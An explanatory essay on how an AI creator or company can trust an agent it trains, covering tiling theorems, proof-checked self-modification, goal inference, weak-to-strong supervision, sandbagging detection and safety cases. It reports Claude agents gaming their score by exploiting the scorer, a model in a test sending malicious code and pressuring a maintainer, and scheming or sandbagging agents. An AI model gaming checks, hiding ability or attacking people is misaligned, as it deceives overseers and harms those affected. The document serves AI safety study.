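The theorems give a creator only weak grounds for trusting an agent it creates. They describe what happens in the limit and don't specify when the inductor's trust becomes reasonable. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport warn that its early beliefs can be almost anything. The theorems also concern an inductor's trust in its own later states, which come from the same procedure. A created agent with new weights and different training is not a later state of its creator, so the theory doesn't imply that the creator should defer to it.

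### When an agent has no reason to change itself

Demski and colleagues define trust differently. One agent trusts another if, given the opportunity, it does not prefer to modify the other. This definition is relative to a set of possible modifications. It applies both to a person judging an AI system and to an agent judging its own future self, and their theorems cover the second case.

The agent they study follows updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Such an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. One version chooses a complete plan for all situations in a single calculation. It is easy to prove that this version never strictly prefers to modify itself, since any behaviour it could force on itself was already available as part of the plan. The three researchers find this result unsatisfying because an agent that makes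 only one decision has no later decision-maker to trust.

A more realistic version of the agent chooses one action at a time and is uncertain about its other choices, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, with no memory of the first press. It earns $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it believes it probably pressed red the first time, it will press red again. An agent like this could have good reason to rewrite itself, so the main theorem has to rule out such cases, and it uses five assumptions to do so.

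| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Fine-Grained Fairness | A self-modification is worth exactly as much as behaving the same way without it |
| Limited Self-Modification | Each modification fixes the response to one other situation and forces no further modifications |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | The agent expects its own procedure for picking a later action to do at least as well as the best pair of actions, present and later |
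| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that its best later action, judged alone, is also the best in combination with its present one |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it always takes the action with the highest expected utility |

Suppose the agent could rewrite itself now so as to force a certain response to a later situation. By the fairness assumption, this is worth the same as an ordinary action now together with that response later. No such pair beats the best available pair. Faith in Joint Argmax says that the agent's own procedure for choosing will do at least as well as the best pair, and the last two assumptions say that this procedure is what the agent will in fact follow if left alone. Therefore

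E(*u* | self-modification) ≤ max E(*u* | ordinary action),

where *u* is the agent's utility and the maximum runs over actions that modify nothing. The agent never needs to know which action it will take later, only how it will choose.

The argument depends heavily on an assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". An unsigned working note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows the agent to be wrong by some amount ε. The conclusion then weakens by only ε, and under further conditions on learning, the average error shrinks towards zero. A small average error can still include rare, large mistakes, which might matter most to a company about to release an agent.

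The theorem also works for any utility function. An agent that cares only about passing its creator's checks has no more reason to change itself than one that cares about security, so a proof that a goal is stable does not show that it is the right goal. The company could apply the definition of trust directly and ask whether it would want to modify the agent if it fully understood it. It would want to modify the check-passing agent, but it could not know this without first finding out the agent's goal.

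### Changes that carry their own proofs

Löb's theorem stops a creator from relying on proofs it has not seen. But if the successor hands over a proof, the creator can check it line by line and accept the conclusion without trusting the successor. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) builds on this with a scheme in which anyone, including a language model, may propose a change to a system if they supply a proof with it. A small, trusted program called the gate checks the proof before the change takes effect. Checking a proof can be easy even when finding it took great skill, and interactive proofs also make use of this difference.

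Amin's worked example is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. In its original form, the expression (2 3 4) has no useful meaning, because 2 is not an operation. One proposal makes a number in first position multiply whatever follows, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. The gate accepts this change because it comes with a proof, written in the proof language Lean, that it only extends the interpreter, so (+ 1 2) still gives 3. Another proposal would double every numerical result. The gate rejects it because (+ 1 2) would then give 6, so no proof of the required kind exists. The system can also change the gate's own rules, but only through another gate one level up.

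A gate like this can't recognise every good change. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that no universal certifier of improvements is possible, and relates this to Rice's theorem, the result that no algorithm can decide non-trivial questions about what arbitrary programs do. The paper counts Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003) as an earlier gate of the same type. The Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected utility. A cautious company could accept a gate that rejects some good changes, since the gate is still safe if it admits no bad ones.

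The Löbian obstacle returns when a system changes its own rules of proof. Amin's companion software, *climber*, handles this by placing the gate that approves changes in a stronger language outside the system. It starts from a very simple logical theory. A Claude model can propose new axioms, but *climber* admits them only with a Lean proof that they are true. Under one admitted rule, whatever the original theory proves is true. With this rule, the enlarged theory proves that the original one is consistent, which the original could not do.

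The step therefore strengthens the theory, unlike a step in the descending chain, which weakens it. The enlarged theory still does not establish its own trustworthiness. That assurance comes from Lean, which users of *climber* have to trust on other grounds. The software's notes describe it as a "one-rung skeleton", with the repeated climb still to be built.

For the coding agent, the company could demand a proof that every page showing a test result first checks that the visitor owns that result. The proof would be just as valid if nobody could read the agent's reasoning. But it would cover only the stated requirement, which somebody has to write down exactly. A programmer can write "shows a result only to its owner" in Lean, but nobody has a comparable formula for "pursues the company's goal", let alone a way to prove that several billion weights satisfy it.

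### Whether the theory applies to neural networks

The main objection to all this work is that Löb's theorem applies to agents that search for proofs, and AI companies do not build agents of that kind. A trained network has no list of axioms, and its weights contain no procedure that anyone can identify as expected utility maximisation. When one Claude model trains another, neither has to prove anything in Peano arithmetic first.

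Demski concedes part of this. In a comment under *Seeking Collaborators*, he says he has lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results can be strong enough and need tricks that look less suspicious. But he regards proof as only the first tool researchers tried on a more general problem. He describes tiling as the study of "how one mindlike thing can trust another mindlike thing". People who rely on an AI system have this problem, and so does an AI system that trains another.

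Another commenter suggested that deep learning belongs in a separate category, for systems whose algorithm nobody knows and whose learning process stays fixed, and that such systems might be easier to reason about. Demski was more pessimistic, and replied that if the algorithm is unknown, nobody can rule out that it contains inner agents with their own views about self-improvement.

His reply seems right about the question, since a creator that trains a more capable agent has to approve it without foreseeing its actions. But the available theorems assume knowledge that the creator lacks. The agent in the 2025 theorem is certain of its own decision procedure, while the company doesn't know whether a trained coding agent's procedure aims at security or at passing the checks. Demski himself writes that tiling results are a long way from offering practical advice, and he suspects that even a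 full solution for agents uncertain about mathematics might offer little insight into when people can trust AI.

Language model researchers have tended to avoid the obstacle. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), a theoretical paper on self-improving models, cites it but requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited simulated period. This makes the check computable, but the check doesn't cover what the successor does afterward, and a scheming agent would have a strong reason to wait until then.

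Deep Blue's programmers had written its search procedure and could read it, though they had no theorem about tiling. For a trained network, the nearest equivalent is the record of its training data and rewards, which shows what its creator tried to teach it.

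## Communicating a goal and checking which goal was learned

An agent's training record shows what its creator tried to teach, but the agent may have learned something else. How far the learned goal can differ from the intended one depends on how the creator conveyed it. The creator can write principles, show examples, reward good attempts or correct mistakes, and most training mixes all four.

Examples show the intended behavior only in the cases someone chose to include. If every sample program that checks who owns a record also has a login page, the coding agent may learn to add the check to pages with a login and leave it out of a download link that works without one. Rewards give each attempt a score but no reason for it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game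 CoastRunners. The agent found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles, so it didn't finish the course.

Corrections can be more informative than examples because they respond to what the agent did. But the creator can correct only the faults it notices, and the agent could learn different lessons from the same correction. After a reviewer objects to a missing ownership check on the test results page, the agent might learn to check ownership everywhere, to check it only on that kind of page, or to hide missing checks better. Written principles can give reasons, and so cover cases that nobody listed. But they don't specify how the reasons apply to those cases, and training on the text doesn't guarantee that the agent will act on it.

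### What written principles leave open

In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the revised Spec's five core values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Instructions follow a chain of command in which OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

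A model can fail to follow a person's intent in two ways. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI warns that a model that follows instructions only literally will fail in cases people did not anticipate. It also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". OpenAI says the model should instead point out what the person may have overlooked and then let them decide. If the clinic asks the coding agent for a page that passes the scanner, the agent should mention that patients could see each other's results, rather than ignore the problem or quietly redesign the website.

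OpenAI applies the same approach to instructions from developers and from itself, including the Spec. An AI that trains another AI should therefore neither read its instructions too literally nor make what it considers improvements to them without saying so. Mowshowitz also notes a new rule against using delegation or indirect action to get around a prohibition. If an AI may not write insecure software, it presumably may not train another AI to write it.

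The five values often conflict, and the Spec can't rank them for every case. Suppose the clinic asks for a page on which any receptionist can open any patient's results. Faithfulness to the clinic's intent favours building it, while harm minimisation favours limiting access. An example in which the agent refuses to publish everyone's records doesn't help with this, because the values don't conflict there. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Spec is that many of its examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do when the decision is hard.

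The Spec also separates OpenAI's own goal from the goal it wants its models to have. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, which models should not pursue autonomously. Models should follow the chain of command and use the broader aim only to resolve ambiguity. A creator that passed on this aim as the goal would therefore train an agent with the wrong goal, even if that agent sincerely tried to benefit humanity.

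According to Newsroom America, OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect its Model Spec. A written specification gives an auditor a definite standard for the agent, but the auditor needs separate evidence that the agent meets it.

### One behaviour, many goals

An agent that aims at security and an agent that aims to pass the creator's checks will behave differently on a task where the checks are wrong, so a good enough test can tell them apart. But Armstrong and Mindermann describe another ambiguity that no test of behaviour can remove. They were studying how an AI might infer what people want, but their mathematics applies to any agent.

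They describe an agent with three objects. The policy π gives the agent's action in every situation. The reward function R is its goal, expressed as a score for every action in every situation. The planner *p* turns a goal into a policy, and it contains all of the agent's skill, ignorance and bias. A planner and a goal fit the agent if

*p*(R) = π.

An observer sees only the policy π and must infer both the planner *p* and the goal R. The theorem is that for every policy and every goal, some planner produces that policy when given that goal. A planner that ignores its goal and always produces π proves this.

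Suppose a coding agent only ever meets two situations, one in which the creator's tests cover record ownership and one in which they don't. In each, it can either write the ownership check or leave it out. Its policy is to write the check only when the tests cover ownership. Each row below fits this policy exactly.

| Goal | How the agent pursues it |
|---|---|
| Security | Well when the tests raise the issue, but otherwise it forgets |
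| Passing the tests with as little code as possible | Perfectly |
| None | It has a fixed habit and would act the same way whatever its goal |
| Insecurity | It defeats its own goal when the tests raise the issue, but otherwise succeeds |

More observation can't eliminate any entries from the table, because the observer has already seen everything the agent does. Armstrong and Mindermann add that someone who acts on a guess about the goal can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

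Scientists usually choose between explanations that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help identify an agent's goal when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate the agent's policy. Given the policy, a very short program can add "and the agent has no goal" or "and the agent wants to do exactly this", so these empty explanations are among the simplest. The explanation people would find reasonable also contains information about which of the agent's actions were mistakes, so it is probably longer.

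If a planner and a goal fit the policy, so does the pair with both signs flipped, which describes an agent that has the opposite goal and consistently does the opposite of what would serve it. Flipping the signs adds almost nothing to the length of the program, so simplicity can't distinguish an agent that pursues security badly from one that tries to undermine it equally badly.

Critics reply that this argument would also discredit physics. Someone could explain all of history with an empty initial universe and a "law" that lists every later event, yet physicists do well by looking for simple laws. Critics add that a reasonable explanation can be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. This reply seems to deserve some weight against the claim that reasonable explanations are longer, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments, but much less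 against the reversed goal. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* observes that two physical theories with identical predictions are interchangeable for making predictions, but someone who intends to promote one of two opposite goals cannot substitute the other.

The company wants secure programs, and it could ignore the agent's motives if it knew the whole policy and the agent never changed. But it has seen only a sample of the policy, and further training changes the agent. Suppose the next round of training makes the agent less forgetful without changing its goal. If the agent aimed at security, it will now write the ownership check everywhere, but if it aimed to pass the tests with little code, it will still leave the check out. Agents that behave identically today can therefore behave very differently after the same further training.

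Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what agents are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They argue that people must share such assumptions because people routinely judge one another's motives and often agree. Someone who finds it absurd that a skilled agent would keep defeating itself can dismiss the possibility that the agent wants insecurity. Someone who also doubts that a skilled agent would keep forgetting the same check is left with test-passing or habit as explanations. Evidence about an agent's skill can therefore be evidence about its goal, but only under an assumption that the agent's behaviour can't confirm.

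Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, show how much an auditor can infer after making an assumption of this kind. They trained a language model to write less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier supplying the reward. They then compared its text with the original model's on the same prompts and tried to recover the reward from the pairs. Their method scores a text *o* as R(*o*) = θ·φ(*o*), where φ is a fixed list of the text's features and θ is the unknown weight on each. The probability that the trained model prefers text *o*₁ to text *o*₂ is

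σ(α[R(*o*₁) − R(*o*₂)]), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

With α set to 1, a text that scores two points higher wins about 88% of the time. The auditor keeps a range of possible values for θ and narrows it with each new batch of pairs, which shows the remaining uncertainty better than a single best guess would. As a final check, the researchers trained the original model on the reward they had inferred, and the model's toxicity fell about as much as it did under the real reward.

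The formula is itself a planner, which assumes that the model usually prefers what it values and that its lapses are random. The researchers fixed α in advance. If an agent systematically worked against its own goal, the method would infer the opposite goal with high confidence. The range of θ can also narrow around a wrong answer if the fixed features leave out what the agent cares about. The researchers could compare the inferred reward with the real one, which an auditor of an unknown agent can't do.

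### Supervising a stronger student

A creator less capable than the agent it trains will give it some wrong examples and scores. Weak-to-strong supervision means training a stronger model with feedback from a weaker one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as an experimental stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves.

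The experiment needs three scores on the same test. One is the weak teacher's own score. Another is the score of the strong student after it trains on the teacher's answers. The third, the ceiling, is the score of the same strong model after it trains on correct answers. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60, the student scores 75 and the ceiling is 80, the PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher gets 0, and one that does as well as it would have if trained on the correct answers gets 1.

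A student might not copy its teacher's mistakes, even though training rewards it for matching them. Burns and colleagues reasoned that a strong model already has good representations of many tasks from its earlier training, so the teacher only has to indicate which task to do. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably also has some representation of whether the code does what the user asked.

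Their results partly supported this. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on answers from a far weaker model, at the level of GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80% of the gap when the training also encouraged it to make confident predictions. Results were much poorer on predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, a task closer to conveying human values than most of the language tasks. No method worked in every setting.

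*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) gives a theoretical explanation for these gains, in which the student's gain over its teacher roughly equals how much the two disagree. This is a problem for a creator, which can measure the disagreement without knowing its cause. An agent may disagree because it rejects the creator's bad security advice or because it has learned a different goal.

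The PGR doesn't solve this problem, because computing the ceiling requires correct answers. Burns and colleagues had them, but note that nobody will have them for tasks that people can't evaluate. They also warn that their experiment may have been too easy. Their strong models had been trained on text by people who could do the tasks well, but no such text exists for superhuman work. A future model may also predict human judgment so well that it learns to imitate its supervisors, including their errors, while GPT-4 was unlikely to have learned how a small model errs.

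### Nine Claude agents and one measure of success

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes a study in which Claude agents far outperformed two human researchers at weak-to-strong supervision. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to use a teacher model with half a billion parameters to train a student with four billion to choose which of two chat replies people prefer. Each agent had its own workspace and access to a shared forum and a server that returned the performance gap recovered (PGR) for every set of predictions the agent submitted. The two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, which amounted to 800 hours of combined work and cost about $18,000.

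The best method also worked on data the agents had not used to develop it, with a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. Another leading method reached 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on coding. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that this method relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much weaker for code.

The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. The method estimates how often the teacher is wrong about different kinds of example and combines these estimates with the stronger model's own leaning. The student then trains on the resulting probability for each answer. The method gained half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report a PGR of 0.78 for it in the original experiment,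 well below the best. The trial shows that a good result on small models can disappear on a large one, but not whether the best method would have done better. The researchers suspect that their way of eliciting Sonnet 4's own opinions was too crude.

The agents were also on the receiving end of a goal. The researchers wanted better ways for a weak model to supervise a strong one, and conveyed this largely through a score. Some agents found ways to raise the score that had nothing to do with supervision:

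- On maths, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and told the student to pick it without consulting the teacher.
- On coding, where the student had to judge whether a program was right, agents ran the programs against tests and read off the result.
- Agents could change one prediction, resubmit the whole set and see whether the PGR rose, which revealed the correct answer for that example.
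- In an extreme case, an agent trained with many random starting points, kept the luckiest result and used it to train the next model.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each patch. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limits were very strict. Testing on unfamiliar data, the usual precaution, missed some shortcuts in the maths and coding data because they worked on the unfamiliar examples too. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, and concludes that people have to inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers.

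The student learned to recognise which reply people would prefer, and a model can do that well without trying to write such replies itself. Even a genuine PGR of 0.97 therefore doesn't establish what the student's goal is. A later experiment, in August 2026, went further by having one Claude model align a stronger one.

### Traits that nobody meant to pass on

The company could read every line of the creator's training data and still miss something the data conveys. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed everything except numbers and separators, then trained a student model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes named cats.

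In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. In the open-weight models they tested, the effect was usually strongest when this addition was of intermediate size, and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

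It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. At the best size, training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher raised the share of a Qwen model's answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%, but only when the test used the same system prompt as the training. With no system prompt, the share was 12.9%.

Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an unstable channel for passing on behaviour, which makes it less likely that a creator's quirks will routinely spread to its successors. Their results don't show whether the channel is also unstable in OpenAI's models, where Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The instability can also make an inherited trait harder to detect, because if the trait appears only under the training prompt, tests that use a different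 prompt will miss it. The company should therefore test the agent with the prompts from its training as well as those it plans to use.

Ordinary, readable text can also shape an agent in ways its writers didn't intend. Much writing about AI, from science fiction to safety research, describes systems that deceive people or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied how much of this writing the training data contained. They then described situations to each model and had it choose between an action its developers would want and a misaligned one. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the model's own values.

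| Training text about AI | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| The usual amount | 45% |
| Most of it removed | 31% |
| Extra stories and articles about misaligned AI | 51% |
| Extra stories and articles about well-behaved AI | 9% |

The extra text made up about 1% of the training data. The well-behaved examples reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6% on questions for which the researchers had written no training text, while the harm from the misaligned examples did not extend to those questions. The benefit also lasted through later training in following instructions and avoiding harm. With a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with the extra good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

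After the later training, the model trained on more text about misaligned AI made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to more bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. A creator therefore can't assume that each document pushes the agent towards the behaviour it describes.

The rewards can also teach something that no individual reward was meant to teach. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) gives a mathematical framework for why traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

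A rough count shows why this might happen. Suppose a creator is limited to 1,000 practice tasks. If they all concern security, each task can reward both a habit of writing secure code and a habit of working out what the grader scores highly. If the creator spreads the tasks evenly over ten subjects, only 100 can reward the security habit, but all 1,000 can still reward the other habit. Creators often add variety so that an agent won't learn something too narrow. If the prediction holds, they should also check whether the agent has learned to do whatever graders score highly in any subject.

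### Knowing the goal without acting on it

Several of these measurements concern what a model knows about a goal. Choosing the reply people prefer requires understanding their preferences, and Tice and colleagues describe their questions as measuring how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave. Adopting a goal means acting on it during a task when another course of action would be easier or earn more reward.

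A model can say that an action is harmful and still take it. In a July 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. The institute had given the model internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards, and reports that no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't lower the rate of attacks. Yet when the institute asked the model about such an attack separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful.

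The model evidently had the relevant concept of harm, so teaching it the concept again would probably achieve little. It is harder to determine why the concept didn't govern its behavior. The model may have given the task more weight than the harm, focused on the task and never considered the harm, or disbelieved what the institute told it about the target. These are different combinations of goal and planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and we can't tell them apart from the attack rate alone.

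The company can look for the same gap in its coding agent by asking the agent whether a page needs an ownership check, then having it build the page in a fresh session. If the agent answers wrongly and omits the check, a clearer principle or a better example may be enough to fix the problem. If it answers correctly but still omits the check, the creator should look at which behaviour training rewarded. If it answers correctly and includes the check, the company has learned something about how the agent handles this kind of page, but still can't tell which of several rival goals the agent has.

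An improvement in behaviour can be just as hard to interpret. In the institute's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they also wrote more often that they were in a test.

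## Measuring what the created agent can do

Newer Claude models may have attacked less in the UK institute's replays because they gave the harm more weight, or because they were better at noticing tests. Measuring how well each model notices tests would help decide between these explanations, so a question about goals can depend on a measure of ability.

An agent's ability also limits the damage a wrong goal can do. A coding agent that aims to leave a back door in the clinic's website is much less of a threat if it can't write one that works. If the agent is much more able than its creator, the creator may be unable to judge its programs. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model reviewed another's actions and had to decide whether it was pursuing a side task. The reviewer's accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models.

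### When an agent is too weak to do harm

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Developers can argue that a system is too weak to cause a catastrophe whatever it is trying to do, which is known as the inability argument. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to justifying the safety of advanced AI systems, gives it six premises:

1. A red team (testers who look for ways to cause harm) has identified the strategies by which users or the AI could cause an unacceptable outcome if nothing restricted the AI.
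2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, and a system that can't do these tasks can't carry out the strategies either.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning that is meant to teach them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has at these tasks.
5. The system will go on failing them as it learns, or as people modify it, during its time in use.
6. The red team is about as good at finding harmful strategies as the users and the AI are.

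Suppose the company fears that its agent could write a flaw that the creator wouldn't notice. As a proxy task, the company could openly ask the agent to write flawed programs and count how many flaws the creator catches. If the creator catches all of them, even after the agent has trained at the task, then the agent couldn't yet secretly sabotage the clinic this way, though the company would still know nothing about what the agent wants.

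*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) distinguishes an agent that is unable to do the harm from one that is unable to scheme in the first place. Capability tests, it explains, help to estimate

P(unacceptable outcome | the AI schemes).

The risk from scheming is this conditional probability multiplied by the probability that the agent schemes. If the conditional probability is 0.001, the risk can't exceed 0.001, however suspicious the company is of the agent's goal. If it is 0.5, only evidence about the goal can reduce the risk much further.

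The probability that an agent completes an attack it attempts can rise quickly as it gets better at each step. If an attack takes five independent steps, an agent that succeeds at each step half the time will complete 3% of its attempts, but one that succeeds at each step nine times in ten will complete 59%. Even at the lower rate, an agent that made a hundred independent attempts without anyone noticing would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once.

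When the paper appeared in 2024, AI developers relied mainly on inability arguments to rule out catastrophic harm. Some of those arguments are now out of date. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, that the freely downloadable model GLM 5.3 broke into six recent versions of Firefox in an offline test, without human help and for about $1,000 each.

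The argument is especially fragile when the agent is more capable than its creator. A creator acting as the red team is probably worse than the agent at finding harmful strategies. A highly autonomous system could also acquire tools or access without anyone intending it to, which would undermine any claim that it can't do some harm because it lacks them.

Developers try to notice the change in time by naming dangerous capabilities in advance. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a safety case that treats these capabilities as red lines and gives evidence that the system hasn't crossed any of them. Outsiders can't always check that evidence. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 account of the risks from automated research, it noted that the account relied substantially on non-public material, including internal test suites (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*).

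Once a system can do the harm, its developer has to argue that something will stop it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls this a control argument if it relies on restrictions that keep a dangerous system from using its capabilities. The paper also counts training a model to refuse dangerous instructions as evidence of an intrinsic limit on what the model can do. That seems wrong for measuring capability, because a model that refuses may still be able to comply, and further training can remove the refusal.

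### Work that is easier to check than to do

A creator can measure an agent stronger than itself by setting tasks whose answers are easier to check than to find. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. The creator can also start from the answer, by choosing two primes and giving the agent only their product. Similarly, it can delete one ownership check from a secure program and ask the agent what is missing. Planting flaws works only for kinds of flaw that the creator already knows about.

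Formal proofs are the clearest case, because software such as Lean can check them for the creator. Programs are nearly as clear a case when good tests exist. A creator that can't write a fast program to sort hospital records can still run the agent's version, time it and confirm that the records come out in order. But as with the ownership check, the agent may have written a program that only works on the tests.

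Forecasts are easy to grade once the event has happened or failed to happen. Suppose the agent gives a probability *p* that a certain page will have a security incident this month. The creator charges it a penalty of (1 − *p*)² if there is an incident and *p*² if there isn't. If the agent's real estimate is *q*, its expected penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

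This is smallest when *p* = *q*, so an agent that is trying to get a good score should report its real estimate. Over many forecasts, the creator can compare the agent with other forecasters, even if the creator is a poor forecaster. The comparison is unreliable if the agent can cause or prevent the incidents.

Many important abilities can't be checked so easily. Even a thousand failed attacks don't prove that a program is secure, because the next one might work. A ten-year security plan may take ten years to grade, and the result is only one case. Often the only check on research judgment, such as deciding which experiment to run, is an expert's opinion, which an agent can improve by becoming more persuasive rather than more competent. Formal protocols for questioning a more capable party might let a creator check some of this work.

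Even on tasks that are easy to check, success is much better evidence of ability than failure is of inability. An agent that finds a valid proof has shown that it can find one, unless it had seen the answer before, but an agent that fails may only have needed a better prompt. This is a problem for the inability argument, which depends on failures.

### Getting an agent to show its full ability

Elicitation means getting a system to show the most it can do, by prompting, tools or further training. It can make a large difference to measured performance even when nothing suggests that a model is holding back. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36% on a set of competition maths problems in its basic setting and 78% when it could reason at length first. Similarly, in the Firefox experiment, Epoch AI couldn't get GLM 5.3 to break into Chrome as well, but Bogaart and colleagues warn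 that better prompting might change that.

Sandbagging is harder to deal with, because the agent deliberately performs below its ability. A scheming coding agent might do badly on a hacking test so that the company places fewer restrictions on it. But sandbagging doesn't prove that the agent has a hidden goal. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer can also cause it by accident, for instance when an attempt to remove a dangerous ability only suppresses it.

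*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) considers whether a test psychologists use to detect faked memory loss could also detect language models that underperform on purpose. Someone who guesses on 100 four-option questions should get about 25 right. A score of 10 would be very unlikely by luck, and suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. But in the paper's experiments, small language models told to underperform tended to favour particular answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. The test can also miss a model that aims for a mediocre score.

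Taylor and his co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested how well sandbagging can be detected in a game between a red team and a blue team. The red team prepared five versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Two of them sandbagged on some tests. When the prompt contained a password, each scored at least ten percentage points higher on at least one of those tests, which proved that it had the ability. The other three were benign, but the red team gave them odd habits to confuse the blue team. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

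The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three benign models as sandbaggers. It then had 80 more hours and permission to train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, worse than chance.

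Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. After training on a single correct demonstration of a test question, the sandbaggers recovered their full performance on that test. Training on other tests, or training the models not to refuse, didn't reliably have this effect. Some benign models also improved after the demonstration, so an improvement alone didn't show that a model had been sandbagging.

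When training raises the agent's score, the company learns more about how well the agent can do, so the reason for the increase hardly matters for an inability argument. The reason matters a great deal for judging the agent's goal, because an agent that had merely misunderstood the test's format is very different from one that was hiding its ability.

Taylor and colleagues tested too few models to estimate a general detection rate. Their sandbaggers might also have been unusually easy to restore, because the red team had trained them to underperform under fixed conditions, whereas a model that sandbagged in pursuit of a goal might adapt. The tests all had clear right answers. Probes did better than behavioural tests on one of the sandbaggers, but gave misleading results because of the benign models' odd habits. According to the survey of related work in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability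 via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), probes also vary between models and generalise poorly to new kinds of deception.

A weaker creator may also lack a source of correct demonstrations. The blue team's came from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1. The creator could instead reward the agent for answers the creator can check, but it would have nothing to reward if the agent never gave a correct one.

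### What a gap of a few points means

To judge how far an agent is ahead of its creator, the company needs to compare them on one scale. A single benchmark is poor for this because strong models soon score close to 100%, and it then can't distinguish them from even stronger ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) introduced the approach, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

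The method comes from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who sat different exams. Each model *m* has a capability C*ₘ*, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty D*_b* and a slope α*_b*. The expected score is

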